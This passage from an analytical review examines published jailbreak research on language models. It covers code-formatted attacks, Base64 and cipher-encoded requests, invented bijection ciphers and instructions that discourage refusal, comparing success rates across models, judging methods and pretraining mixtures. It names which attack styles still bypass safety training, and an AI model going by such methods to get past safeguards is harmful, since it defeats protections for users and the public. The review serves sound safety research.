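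The rise in the averages comes mainly from three models. On Claude 2 and two versions of GPT-4, the success rate rose from 12–24 per cent in the first format to 80–84 per cent in the third. On the other five models, the third format succeeded less often than the second. For Llama 2 7B, the smallest model, the rates across the three formats were 33, 88 and 54 per cent. Moving further from prose made the stronger models refuse less, but Ren and colleagues noticed that the weaker ones often misunderstood the third format and carried out the wrong task.

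The paper's headline success rate, above 80 per cent on every model, is for the format that worked best on each model. Even so, the code method was far more successful than other attacks at the time. It succeeded 84 and 89 per cent of the time on the two Claude models, where four competing attacks succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time.

### The same method on newer models

In September 2026, Liang and colleagues published a re-test with 50 AdvBench requests and eight models from 2024 and 2025. The method from *CodeAttack* had an average success rate of only 28 per cent. It succeeded with three of the 50 requests on GPT-5 chat and two on Claude Sonnet 4.

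Other methods that use code did much better. CodeChameleon, also from 2024, has a fixed format that combines code with encryption. In CodeMimicry, Liang and colleagues' own method, a second model writes a new programming task for each request and revises it after a failure, for up to five tries. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo also use a second model to revise the request, but in ordinary prose.

| Method | Format | Average, eight models | GPT-5 chat | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
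|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | code, fixed | 28% | 6% | 4% | 62% |
| CodeChameleon | code, fixed | 85% | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| CodeMimicry | code, adaptive | 96% | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| PAIR | prose, adaptive | 34% | 18% | 0% | 40% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | prose, adaptive | 37% | 4% | 0% | 46% |

CodeMimicry succeeded on 96 per cent of requests when any of five tries could count, but on only 75.5 per cent at the first try, which is less than CodeChameleon managed without any revision. The fairer comparison is with the two adaptive prose methods, because Liang and colleagues gave all three the same number of tries and the same model to write the attacks. CodeMimicry's success rate was about 60 percentage points higher on average. On Claude Sonnet 4, it nearly always succeeded, while the prose methods never did. The researchers designed one of the methods they compared and may have tuned it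 more carefully than the others, but a difference this large suggests that several models from 2025 were still much easier to coerce with code than with prose.

How far the 2024 method's success rate has fallen is less certain. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on ten models from 2023 to 2025 and found an average success rate of about 54 per cent, ranging from 28 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 80 per cent on Qwen3-235B. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both teams tested, Xu and colleagues report 40 per cent and Liang and colleagues report 20 per cent. Those two figures come from different test sets, but Liang and colleagues also tried 70 requests from HarmBench, the set that Xu and colleagues used, and the rate was only 17 per cent.

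The fall from 78 to 28 per cent needs careful reading, because two teams can differ by a factor of two on the same attack and the same model. Ren and colleagues' study and the re-test had no models in common and used different judges. The starting point is also uncertain, because 78 per cent is the average for the most successful of three formats. The fall would be from 51 to 28 per cent if measured from the least successful format.

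### Sample sizes and repeated tries

Most of the newer figures come from 50 requests per model. Two successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from below 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. A sample this small is enough to establish that the 2024 method does badly on Claude Sonnet 4, but not that it does worse there than on GPT-5 chat.

The number of tries matters more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for an attack that succeeds with probability p on each independent try:

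P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of working at least once in 90 tries. The researchers also sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B in plain prose, 100 times each. One of their judges, a language model, rated at least one answer as successful for half of the requests.

Repeating a real attack helps less than the formula predicts, because the easier requests succeed early and the harder ones remain. A first-try success rate of 75.5 per cent would imply 94 per cent after two tries and 99.9 per cent after five. CodeMimicry reached 88 per cent after two and 96 per cent after five, even though it could use its failures to improve later tries.

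### Errors by the judge

A judge's mistakes can change a success rate by even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation rather than code, putting harmful requests into languages with little training data. The success rate was 96 per cent when a program judged the answers by looking for phrases of refusal, and 2.7 per cent when a language model judged whether they were specific and convincing. On one of the three models they tested, 31 of 50 final answers only translated the request back into English.

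Code makes it harder to judge whether an attack succeeded. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* reports that irrelevant material in answers, such as snippets of code, caused one common type of judge to misjudge many attacks, and that most judging methods overestimated success. It also found that weaker models struggled with CodeChameleon's complicated tasks and often gave irrelevant answers. A careless judge may count such an answer as a success if it contains a long, confident-looking program.

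In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the judging method from *CodeAttack*. They collected 330 answers by GPT-4o mini to eleven kinds of attack, left out the obvious refusals, and labelled the rest by hand. The judging method agreed with the labels 75 per cent of the time. We calculate from their reported error rates that the method counted 115 answers as successes and people counted 73, with only 53 answers counted by both.

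Ren and colleagues had reported 95 per cent agreement between their judge, GPT-4, and people. The two figures are less contradictory than they look, because Huang and colleagues kept only the difficult cases and ran the method with a smaller model as the judge, while Ren and colleagues separated the answer from the surrounding code before judging it. We therefore can't apply the error rate from one study to the other. But if the original judge was even slightly too generous, part of the apparent decline since 2024 would come from a change in judging.

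Liang and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if their judge, GPT-5 chat, gave the answer 10 on a scale of 1 to 10. When they compared several judges with four human experts on 300 answers, GPT-5 chat agreed with the experts about 90 per cent of the time, and a search for refusal phrases agreed 56 per cent. They also ran the programs that the models had written in successful attacks, and 97 per cent worked. Most of the answers were therefore not broken code, though a program can run without doing anything harmful.

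Judging errors inflate success rates more when an attack is tried repeatedly, because it counts as successful if the judge wrongly marks even one answer as a success. In one case described in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that drew many answers had the highest reported success rate of those compared, but the lowest after a correction for these false alarms. According to *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested smaller models, the reported rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

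The large gaps between code and prose in Liang and colleagues' table are probably real despite these problems, because the same judge scored every method. Scoring errors alone could produce a 60-point gap only if the judge were wrong about code far more often than about prose. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable.

### Why one method fades and others still work

Liang and colleagues suggest that fixed methods are vulnerable because they give every request the same recognisable structure. Once a method is public, a developer can add examples of it to safety training or write a filter that detects it, which makes all requests in that format less likely to succeed. An adaptive method varies the programming task and changes it after each refusal, so its requests share less structure for the developer to recognise.

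If the lower success rates are real, the newer models are presumably refusing more requests. Misunderstanding explained some failures in 2024, but it is unlikely to explain the decline, because the newer models are better at programming and should misread fewer tasks.

CodeChameleon doesn't fit this explanation well. It is also a fixed method and appeared in the same year as *CodeAttack*, yet it still succeeded 85 per cent of the time on average. But on Llama 3.1 70B it did worse than the method from *CodeAttack*, succeeding 48 per cent of the time compared with 62 per cent. Developers may have trained against some published methods and missed others, or some formats may be harder to train against. The companies reveal too little about their safety training for outsiders to decide between these possibilities.

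Attacks that don't use code have also become less successful. Huang and colleagues tried their eleven attacks on twelve Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell from older to newer models within a family. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, one attack that doesn't rely on code succeeded at least 91 per cent of the time on four older models, but only 5 per cent of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on three other recent models. The method from *CodeAttack* declined less sharply. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, well above the average of 23 per cent for all thirteen attacks.

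Requests written as code are harder to defend against as a category than any single method is. A developer can block one format without inconveniencing anyone, but a request can be written as a programming task in countless ways, and most programming tasks are ordinary work that customers pay for. Safety training has to teach the model to recognise a harmful purpose in all of these forms. The success of adaptive methods in 2026 indicates that the models Liang and colleagues tested had not learned to do this reliably.

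It is less clear whether more recent models have learned this. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises, including encodings and role play, succeeded in 0.17 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent on Fable 5. Franco didn't run them on the third model, Fable 5.1. An adaptive search, in which another model kept revising the request, succeeded on 5 to 9 per cent of requests across all three.

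As with code-formatted requests, fixed methods fail and adaptive ones still sometimes succeed. The success rates are much lower, though Franco also used a demanding standard, counting an answer only if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, rated it harmful. For two adaptive and persuasive methods on Opus 4.8, the combined success rate was 5.8 per cent by that rule, 10.4 per cent if one judge was enough, and 1.4 per cent if all five had to agree. Franco doesn't report code-formatted requests separately, so the gap between code and prose on these models could be large or could have disappeared.

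### Do the details point to training on code?

Ren and colleagues proposed that training on code gives models a bias towards completing programs, and that this bias outweighs their caution. They tested the idea by adding unrelated, harmless code to their prompts. The success rate rose from 32 to 42 per cent on GPT-4 Turbo and from 36 to 54 per cent on Claude 2. Adding the same code to requests in plain prose left the success rate at zero.

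These results fit a bias towards completing programs, but the increases are only five and nine extra successes out of 50, and the first could easily be chance. Any long, harmless addition, code or not, might also distract the model from the request. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to add an equally long passage of unrelated prose to the same code-formatted requests.

They replaced some of the code in their prompts with English instructions. On GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate fell from 12 to 2 per cent in one format and from 32 to 4 per cent in another. On Claude 2, it fell from 24 to 2 per cent in the first format but only from 36 to 34 per cent in the second. Prompts with more code usually succeeded more often, but the size of the effect depended on the model and the format.

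Ren and colleagues repeated 50 requests in three programming languages. They expected requests in the rarer languages to succeed more often because safety training would be less likely to carry over to them.

| Model | Python | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 24% | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12% | 16% | 40% |
| Claude 1 | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 90% | 92% |

The jump from 24 to 74 per cent on Claude 2 is far too large to be chance. The rarity of the programming language is a poor explanation, because C++ is one of the most common languages in public collections of code and it worked almost as well as Go. On GPT-4 Turbo, C++ prompts had results similar to Python prompts. Perhaps Anthropic's safety training for Claude 2 happened to include harmful requests mostly in Python, or perhaps the automatic translation from Python changed the prompts in some other way. The two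 older models answered nearly everything in any language, so their results are little help in comparing languages.

Two years later the effect had almost vanished. Liang and colleagues tried their adaptive method on Llama 3.3 70B in four languages. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time in Python, Julia and Java and 96 per cent in Go, a difference of one request out of 50. They concluded that the weakness comes from completing code in general and has little to do with the particular language.

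However, success rates this close to 100 per cent could hardly be higher in a rarer language. The average number of tries is more informative. It was 1.18 in Python, 1.44 in Julia and 1.58 in Go and Java, so the most common language needed slightly fewer tries. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of Python in training data, but Ren and colleagues had used the same imbalance to explain why Python worked worse. A model may understand a common language better, which would raise the success rate, and also have more safety training in it, which would lower the rate. Without knowing the size of each effect, we can't use the language results to confirm that training on code is responsible.

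The instructions that accompany the code are a more serious problem for that explanation, since CodeMimicry's success on GPT-4o fell from 90 to 36 per cent without them. The part that discourages a refusal seems to matter most. When Liang and colleagues removed only that part, the success rate was 32 per cent, about the same as when they removed all the instructions. When they reworded all the instructions instead, it was still 72 per cent. Instructions that discourage refusal predate these attacks and also work in prose, so the drop looks like a case of competing objectives.

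Code still has some effect by itself. Its success rate without the instructions was 36 per cent, slightly higher than the 32 per cent that PAIR achieved on GPT-4o with up to five tries in prose. But the 90 per cent rate for code and instructions together can't be split into 36 points for code and 54 for the instructions, because the instructions may work only because they ask the model to finish a program. Researchers could test this by sending the same requests in prose with equivalent instructions. If success stayed near 90 per cent, code would be contributing little, and if it fell close to zero, the instructions would depend on the code.

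Even the version with only code contained some English. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues removed much of the English from inside the programs but kept the surrounding instructions, and the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 90 to 20 per cent. The removed text may have been needed to convey the attacker's request, so the fall could reflect misinterpretation as much as caution. Either way, the success rates of these attacks measure how models respond to a mixture of code and prose.

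## Do encodings and ciphers work because of code training?

An encoded request usually contains no program to complete, so the model's tendency to complete code can't explain why such requests succeed. If training on code helps them succeed, it must do so by teaching the model to read the encoding.

An encoding is a fixed rule for writing text in different symbols, and anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. A cipher is an encoding meant to keep the text secret, although most of the ciphers in these studies are easy to break.

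### How "Hi" becomes "SGk="

Base64 lets computers send any kind of data as ordinary letters, digits and a few signs. A byte is eight bits (zeros or ones), and an English letter takes up one byte. Base64 regroups the bits into sixes and gives each of the 64 possible six-bit patterns its own character. GNU's *4.7 base64*, a page from a manual on email formats, explains that this turns three bytes into four characters and makes the data about 33 per cent longer.

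| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Two letters | H, i |
| As bytes | 01001000 01101001 |
| Regrouped in sixes | 010010 000110 1001 |
| Last group filled up with zeros | 010010 000110 100100 |
| As numbers | 18, 6, 36 |
| As Base64 characters | S, G, k |

Base64 text comes in blocks of four characters, so an equals sign fills the last place and the result is "SGk=".

A model can learn to read Base64 without doing the arithmetic. If its training text includes enough encoded strings near their decoded text, learning the connection helps it predict the next token. It can't swap one character for one letter, because the bits of a letter may be split between two characters. The "i" in "Hi" is spread over "G" and "k", while "i" alone becomes "aQ==". But a letter can occupy only three positions in a three-byte group, so a common word has few encoded forms, and a model could memorise them.

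*Base64Bench*, a test from 2025, suggests that small models mostly memorise, while larger ones can also handle strings they haven't memorised. It asked models to encode and decode 1,700 strings without writing out any reasoning or using tools. Models with about 8 billion parameters could handle little beyond a few common words, and those with about 17 billion began to have some success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58 per cent of the random strings about 130 characters long, which it could not have memorised in advance. That model and Claude Sonnet 4 had the best overall scores, 76 and 74 per cent.

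### Base64 requests in 2023

*Jailbroken* tested 32 harmful requests encoded in Base64. The encoded requests succeeded 34 per cent of the time with GPT-4 and 38 per cent with Claude v1.3, compared with 3 per cent and 0 per cent for the same requests in plain prose. With the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, they succeeded only 3 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent of the answers were unclear. That model couldn't follow a harmless request in Base64 either, so its failure to understand the encoding protected it.

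GPT-4 still refused 66 per cent of the encoded requests and Claude 56 per cent, so their safety training often worked on Base64. When the researchers encoded only the request, not the answer, the attack succeeded 9 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude. Being able to read a harmful request in Base64 was therefore not enough to make either model answer it.

Like GPT-3.5 Turbo, smaller open models have had trouble reading encoded text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B couldn't decode Base64, and that none of the models tested could read ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Base64 had a limited effect on two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. About a fifth of their answers scored above 0.3 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, and the share was no higher for the larger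 model.

### Well-known ciphers, then and now

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested a wider range of encodings with a method called CipherChat. Their most successful English encoding replaces each character with its ASCII number. Averaged over 11 topics, it obtained harmful answers 23.7 per cent of the time from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 per cent from GPT-4. The table shows their results for requests about crime. People judged an answer "sensible" if it was natural and relevant, whether or not it was harmful. A dash means the model produced hardly any sensible answers.

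| Form of the request | Sensible, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sensible, GPT-4 | Harmful, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | – | 55% |
| Caesar cipher (letters moved three places) | 0% | 94% | – | 73% |
| ASCII numbers | 48% | 100% | 37% | 68% |
| Instructions about a cipher, but plain English | 100% | 96% | 38% | 71% |

GPT-4 could read Morse code and the Caesar cipher and GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't, so the stronger model was easier to coerce. But in the last row, the prompt talked about a cipher and included examples of harmful answers without encoding anything, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers about as often as with real ciphers. When the prompt had the examples but didn't mention ciphers, only 1 per cent of its answers were harmful. Much of the method's success may therefore have come from the instructions around the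 request, which a model can follow without decoding anything.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* makes the same criticism of this kind of research. Comparing only plain and encoded requests means attributing the effects of the surrounding template to the encoding. To separate the two, the researchers also tested the template without the encoding. They gave each model harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones, too.

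CipherChat now does much worse on most models. In the 2026 re-test by Liang and colleagues, its average success rate across eight models was about 15 per cent. It never succeeded on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 or two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. The rate was 6 per cent on GPT-4o, 12 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 22 per cent on GPT-5 chat. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception at 78 per cent, and without that model the average would be below 6 per cent.

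The two Claude models that never complied with CipherChat attacks were also the best at decoding Base64 in *Base64Bench*. CipherChat uses other encodings, but these models can very likely decode ciphers such as the Caesar cipher too. Their ability to decode, whatever its source, did not make them easy to coerce by this method.

A success rate of zero can also mean that the model refuses every encoded request, harmful or not. Only harmless encoded requests can distinguish such a model from one that reads the request and recognises the harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* compared four models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. In plain text, the models differed widely in how often they refused harmful requests and little in how often they refused harmless ones. When the requests were encoded, the models differed little on the harmful requests and widely on the harmless ones.

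Code-formatted and encoded requests often succeed on different models. On Llama 3.1 70B, the method from *CodeAttack* succeeded 62 per cent of the time and CipherChat never did. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 20 and 78 per cent. A model's weakness to code is therefore a poor predictor of its weakness to ciphers. If training on code were the main reason for both weaknesses, we might expect them to occur in the same models. This isn't decisive, because the abilities to read code and ciphers could both come from training on code, while each developer's safety training covered a different one.

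### Ciphers invented for the occasion

Yuan and colleagues reported that made-up ciphers, which couldn't have appeared in pretraining, didn't work. A year later, Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, got such ciphers to work on newer models with much longer prompts. Their method teaches the model, within the conversation, a random substitution for the letters of the alphabet. The substitution is one-to-one (a bijection), so it can be reversed.

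They tested it on the 320 requests in HarmBench. For comparison, they tried 11 known encodings, including Base64 and Morse code, and counted a request as a success if any of the 11 worked.

| Model | Invented ciphers | Tries per request | Any of 11 known encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82% | 20 | 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78% | 20 | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 20 | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 36 | 15% |
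| GPT-4o | 59% | 40 | 28% |

The comparison favours the invented ciphers, which had two to four times as many tries. These figures count repeated tries, which more than doubled the success rate on every model. The judging was strict, because people checked every answer that a language model had marked as harmful and removed the false positives.

Huang, Li and Tang conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. Their main results only partly support this. Attacks succeeded most often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Opus resisted slightly better than the smaller Haiku, and GPT-4o slightly better than GPT-4o mini. The conclusion depends more on a separate analysis of 35 requests at many levels of difficulty, in which the stronger model in a family had the higher peak attack success rate.

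The effect of cipher difficulty is clearer. The smaller models mostly refused when the cipher was easy and mostly wrote gibberish when it was very hard, giving the most harmful answers in between. Stronger models could handle harder ciphers. A later study, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), also found that models refuse when the cipher is easy, up to a difficulty threshold that varies by model, and that some write their refusals in the cipher.

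Models sometimes refuse harmful requests written in a random, newly invented cipher. This is hard to reconcile with mismatched generalization, because no developer can have included that cipher in safety training. Huang, Li and Tang suggest that ciphers work through overload instead: translating uses much of the model's limited computation, leaving less for recognising harm. In support, they found that scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell steadily as the cipher got harder.

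Alternatively, the model may refuse requests in an easy cipher because the cipher changes only some of the letters and the model can still recognise harmful words. If overload is the better explanation, training on code plays no special role in the failure to refuse, and any sufficiently demanding task might have the same effect. Code training could still matter by helping the model learn the cipher.

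### Where the ability to decode comes from

The most informative evidence comes from shift ciphers, which move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The 25 possible shifts are about equally hard to decode, but some are far more common in ordinary text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 sentences for each shift. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent correctly for a shift of one place, 76 per cent for three and about 50 per cent for 13, but less than 3 per cent for every other shift. With a shift of two, it turned "Well, if they don't come, so be it" into "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

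The three shifts GPT-4 could read were the ones the researchers found mentioned most often in C4, the web corpus without source code. These ciphers could therefore have appeared often in a model's training data even if it contained no code. According to *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), people on internet forums use ROT13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and shifts of one and three are common in tutorials on codebreaking.

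McCoy and colleagues counted documents that mention a shift, whether or not they contain encoded text, and had to assume that C4 resembles GPT-4's training data. The counts also don't fully match GPT-4's performance, because ROT13 was by far the most common of the three shifts but GPT-4 read it least well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have trained on a different balance of forums and tutorials. Shift ciphers are also a standard programming exercise, so code may have contributed examples too. The results show that familiarity matters, but not which documents supplied it.

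Results on Morse code support the same conclusion. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that models read it far better than Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a pattern of two symbols. Both make the text about seven or eight times longer in tokens, so length can't easily explain the gap. The researchers attribute the gap to the abundance of dots and dashes in pretraining text. A related study, *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025), concludes that models decrypt only text encoded with methods that occur in pretraining corpora. That conclusion is too strong, because invented ciphers had worked a year earlier. Neither study examined a model's training data.

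Base64 is the best candidate for an encoding that models learned from code. Programmers often store images, keys and test data in Base64 inside source files, and the code that does the encoding may appear next to its result. But Base64 also appears in email attachments and web pages. The blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* proposes that models learn it because it helps them predict the text of those pages. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody seems to have tested it, and McCoy and colleagues didn't count Base64.

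No published study appears to trace the ability to read encodings to source code. Such a study would need to pretrain otherwise identical models with and without code, then test how well each decodes harmless text. A third model, trained on code with every encoded string removed, would help show whether any effect comes from those strings or from practice at following exact rules. Testing Base64 would require larger models, since those with 8 billion parameters can hardly read it, and pretraining several of them is expensive.

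For invented ciphers, such a test could borrow a method from *ICL CIPHERS* (2025), which replaces words in worked examples according to a fixed, reversible rule. A model has to learn the rule from the examples and can't rely only on what it remembers. Comparing how models trained with and without code perform on this task would show whether code training improves their ability to learn such rules from examples.

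### Code or general ability?

The rival explanation is that a more capable model can read more kinds of input, whatever data made it capable. The contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 fits this, as do the results by model size in *Base64Bench*. But larger models have usually been trained on more text of every kind, including code, so comparisons by size can't separate the two explanations.

General ability alone doesn't explain GPT-4's results on shift ciphers. GPT-4 was worse at shifting letters by two places than by one or three, although the same method works for all of them. It also decoded ROT13 correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words, so it was partly guessing what the sentence ought to be. In 2023, much of what looked like decoding relied on familiarity with particular ciphers and with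 English.

More recent models rely less on familiarity. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* found signs of both memorisation and real reasoning when models decode step by step. In the cryptanalysis benchmark, o4-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, did much better than GPT-4o on a cipher that reverses the alphabet. Invented ciphers depend even more on general learning, because the model must learn the rule during the conversation.

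The case for code as the main cause is therefore weak for shift ciphers and Morse code, which are common in other text, and untested for Base64. A large model pretrained without source code could probably still read most of these encodings if its corpus included forums, tutorials and ordinary web pages. For invented ciphers, developers have no particular set of documents to remove. If code helps a model learn them, it probably does so by improving the model's general ability to follow rules and learn from examples, so removing code would also weaken that ability on harmless tasks.

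## Does leaving code out of pretraining make a model harder to jailbreak?

Attack studies can't isolate the effect of leaving code out of pretraining, because nearly all the models they test were trained on code. The closest thing to a direct test is a set of 150 models that Chang and colleagues trained in 2026. Three of their 25 data recipes use versions of the same corpus: one complete, one without code, and one without code or mathematics. Models pretrained without code failed to refuse jailbreak prompts almost as often as models pretrained with it. The small difference could easily be due to chance, but the study has too few models to rule out an effect of several percentage points.

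Chang and colleagues studied whether two pretraining runs on the same data would be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, not how code affects vulnerability. They don't compare these three recipes with one another, but we can do so using a table in their appendix.

### The models and the prompts

The base models came from *DataDecide* (2025), for which Magnusson, Tai and colleagues had pretrained 1,050 models to find out how well small experiments predict which data will produce the best larger model. At the largest size, 1 billion parameters, they completed three runs of every data recipe, each on 100 billion tokens. The runs of a recipe differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. They released all the models, so others could add safety training without repeating the pretraining.

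Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on 866,138 examples, 110,800 of them about safety, and continued with preference tuning. Because every model had the same post-training data, a difference between recipes must come from pretraining or chance.

They then tested the models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, each of which wraps a harmful request in text meant to prevent a refusal. Of these, 1,212 combined one of 300 requests with one of 91 human-written templates, and the rest came from a public collection called WildJailbreak. They had removed prompts that overlapped heavily with the post-training data, since a model might refuse those only because it had seen them before. They collected 20 answers per prompt from each model, about 9.6 million in total. WildGuard,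 a language model built to classify such exchanges, labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

### How much code the recipes leave out

The corpus is Dolma 1.7, a public collection of web pages, code, academic papers, books and forum posts. Magnusson and colleagues report that they removed its code by omitting two sources: StarCoder, a large collection of program files, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers. They don't report how many tokens this removed.

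We can estimate the share from *Dolma* (2023), Ai2's description of the corpus. StarCoder has 263.8 billion tokens and Stack Exchange has 19.6 billion, which together make up 12.3 per cent of the 2,308.5 billion total. When Ai2 trained its own model on the corpus, it used only half of two large web sources, which reduced the total to 1,715.1 billion tokens and raised the code sources' share to 16.5 per cent. Magnusson and colleagues could have used either mixture, so they removed between 12 and 17 per cent. This is a realistic amount to remove, since SmolLM3 and Soofi S have similar code shares.

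The third recipe also omits papers from a scientific archive, a collection of mathematical web pages, and Algebraic Stack, a collection of mathematical code. In total, it leaves out 15 to 20 per cent of the corpus.

Neither recipe is free of code. The recipe without code still includes Algebraic Stack, at less than 1 per cent of its tokens, and both recipes include web pages, some of which contain code snippets. Removing Stack Exchange also removed some text that isn't code, because it has sites about cooking and English grammar as well as programming.

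Every model of this size trained on 100 billion tokens, so a model without code read 12 to 17 billion more tokens from the remaining sources. Magnusson and colleagues don't say how they adjusted the proportions. If they kept the other sources in the same ratio, roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the extra tokens came from web pages. The experiment therefore compares code with additional web text, and if that text affects refusals, we can't separate its effect from that of removing code.

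### Three recipes compared

The table gives the results for each recipe, averaged over six models. The last two columns are corrected for the judge's mistakes. C4 is the web corpus without source code.

| Pretraining data | Non-refusal rate, as judged | Corrected rate | Published interval for the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 54.5% | 28.7% | 23.7–33.5% |
| Dolma 1.7 without code | 53.6% | 28.2% | 23.3–32.8% |
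| Dolma 1.7 without code or mathematics | 51.9% | 27.3% | 22.5–31.8% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 53.8% | 28.4% | 23.4–33.1% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Flan | 50.8% | 26.7% | 22.1–31.2% |
| C4 | 51.5% | 27.1% | 22.4–31.6% |

Removing code lowered the judged rate by 0.9 points, and removing mathematics as well lowered it by 2.6 points. Both changes are in the direction we would expect if training on code makes models easier to jailbreak. But removing Flan, a collection of instructions with model answers, lowered the rate by 3.7 points, and removing Reddit lowered it by 0.7 points, about as much as removing code.

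To judge whether such gaps mean anything, we need to know how much the rate varies when the recipe stays the same. Chang and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 2.7 points between pretraining runs of one recipe and 2.1 points between rounds of post-training on one run. The noise from sampling only 20 answers per prompt is negligible, at 0.15 points. A recipe's average comes from three runs with two rounds of post-training each, so its standard error is

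√(2.7²/3 + 2.1²/6) ≈ 1.8 points.

The difference between two such averages has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 2.5 points. The gap for code is about a third of a standard error, and the gap for code and mathematics is about one. Both are well below the roughly two standard errors that researchers conventionally require before treating a gap as more than chance.

The 95 per cent interval for the effect of removing code extends from a 5.8-point reduction to a 4.0-point increase. For removing both code and mathematics, it extends from a 7.5-point reduction to a 2.3-point increase. These calculations assume that the Dolma recipes vary between runs about as much as the average recipe does. We can't check that precisely with only three runs of each recipe.

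The result can't rule out a small effect, but it does limit how large the effect of code could be. Even at the favourable end of the interval, removing code would lower the judged non-refusal rate only from 54.5 to about 49 per cent, so most of the prompts that worked on models pretrained with code would still work on models pretrained without it. Geiping and colleagues suggested in a preprint that many attacks stem from pretraining on code. If "many" means most, that looks wrong for prose jailbreaks on models of this size.

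The other recipes allow a rougher comparison. Seven of the 25 include a dedicated source of code and eighteen don't, and the average judged rate is 52.8 per cent in both groups. The exact match is partly luck, because one unusual recipe without a code source had a rate of 66.4 per cent, and excluding it would lower that group's average to 52.0. The groups also differ in much besides code, and many of the recipes are variants of the same few corpora. The comparison can't isolate the effect of code, but it gives no sign of a large one.

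The recipes with the lowest and highest rates both consist of web pages with no separate code source. The lowest rate, 46.4 per cent, came from a recipe that used the top tenth of a web collection according to a quality filter. The highest, 66.4 per cent, came from one that used only the 3 per cent of pages that a classifier rated most educational. That gap of 20 points is eight times the standard error, so the study can detect a large effect of pretraining data. The choice of web pages can evidently matter much more than removing the code did here. Replacing the safety data also lowered the rate on all three recipes where the researchers tried it, from 49 to 25 per cent on one and from about 52 per cent to 36 and 38 per cent on the others.

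### How many runs a better test would need

A researcher planning a new experiment would first choose the smallest effect worth detecting, δ. The usual aim is 80 per cent power, which means that if the effect is real, the experiment has a four-in-five chance of finding it at the conventional 5 per cent significance level. With one round of post-training per run, the number of runs needed for each recipe is

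n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.7² + 2.1²) / δ² ≈ 183 / δ².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The factor of 2 is there because both recipes' averages are uncertain.

| True difference between recipes | Runs needed per recipe |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 |
| 2 points | 46 |
| 0.9 points, the gap observed for code | 227 |

The existing three runs, with two rounds of post-training each, have 80 per cent power to detect only differences of about 7 points or more. Adding rounds of post-training takes little compute and would help, but it can't replace more pretraining runs. Two rounds per run would lower the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point difference from 46 to 38. At least 29 runs would be needed however many rounds each had, because more post-training wouldn't remove the variation between runs.

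Chang and colleagues repeated some of the pretraining themselves, so we know roughly how much compute it takes. One run of a 1-billion-parameter model took about 745 GPU-hours, or four days on a machine with eight GPUs. Three runs of each recipe already exist, so detecting a difference of 5 points would take ten new runs and about 7,500 GPU-hours, compared with about 11,400 for their whole study. That is well within reach of a university group with access to a large cluster. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take far more compute, with 86 new runs and about 64,000 GPU-hours.

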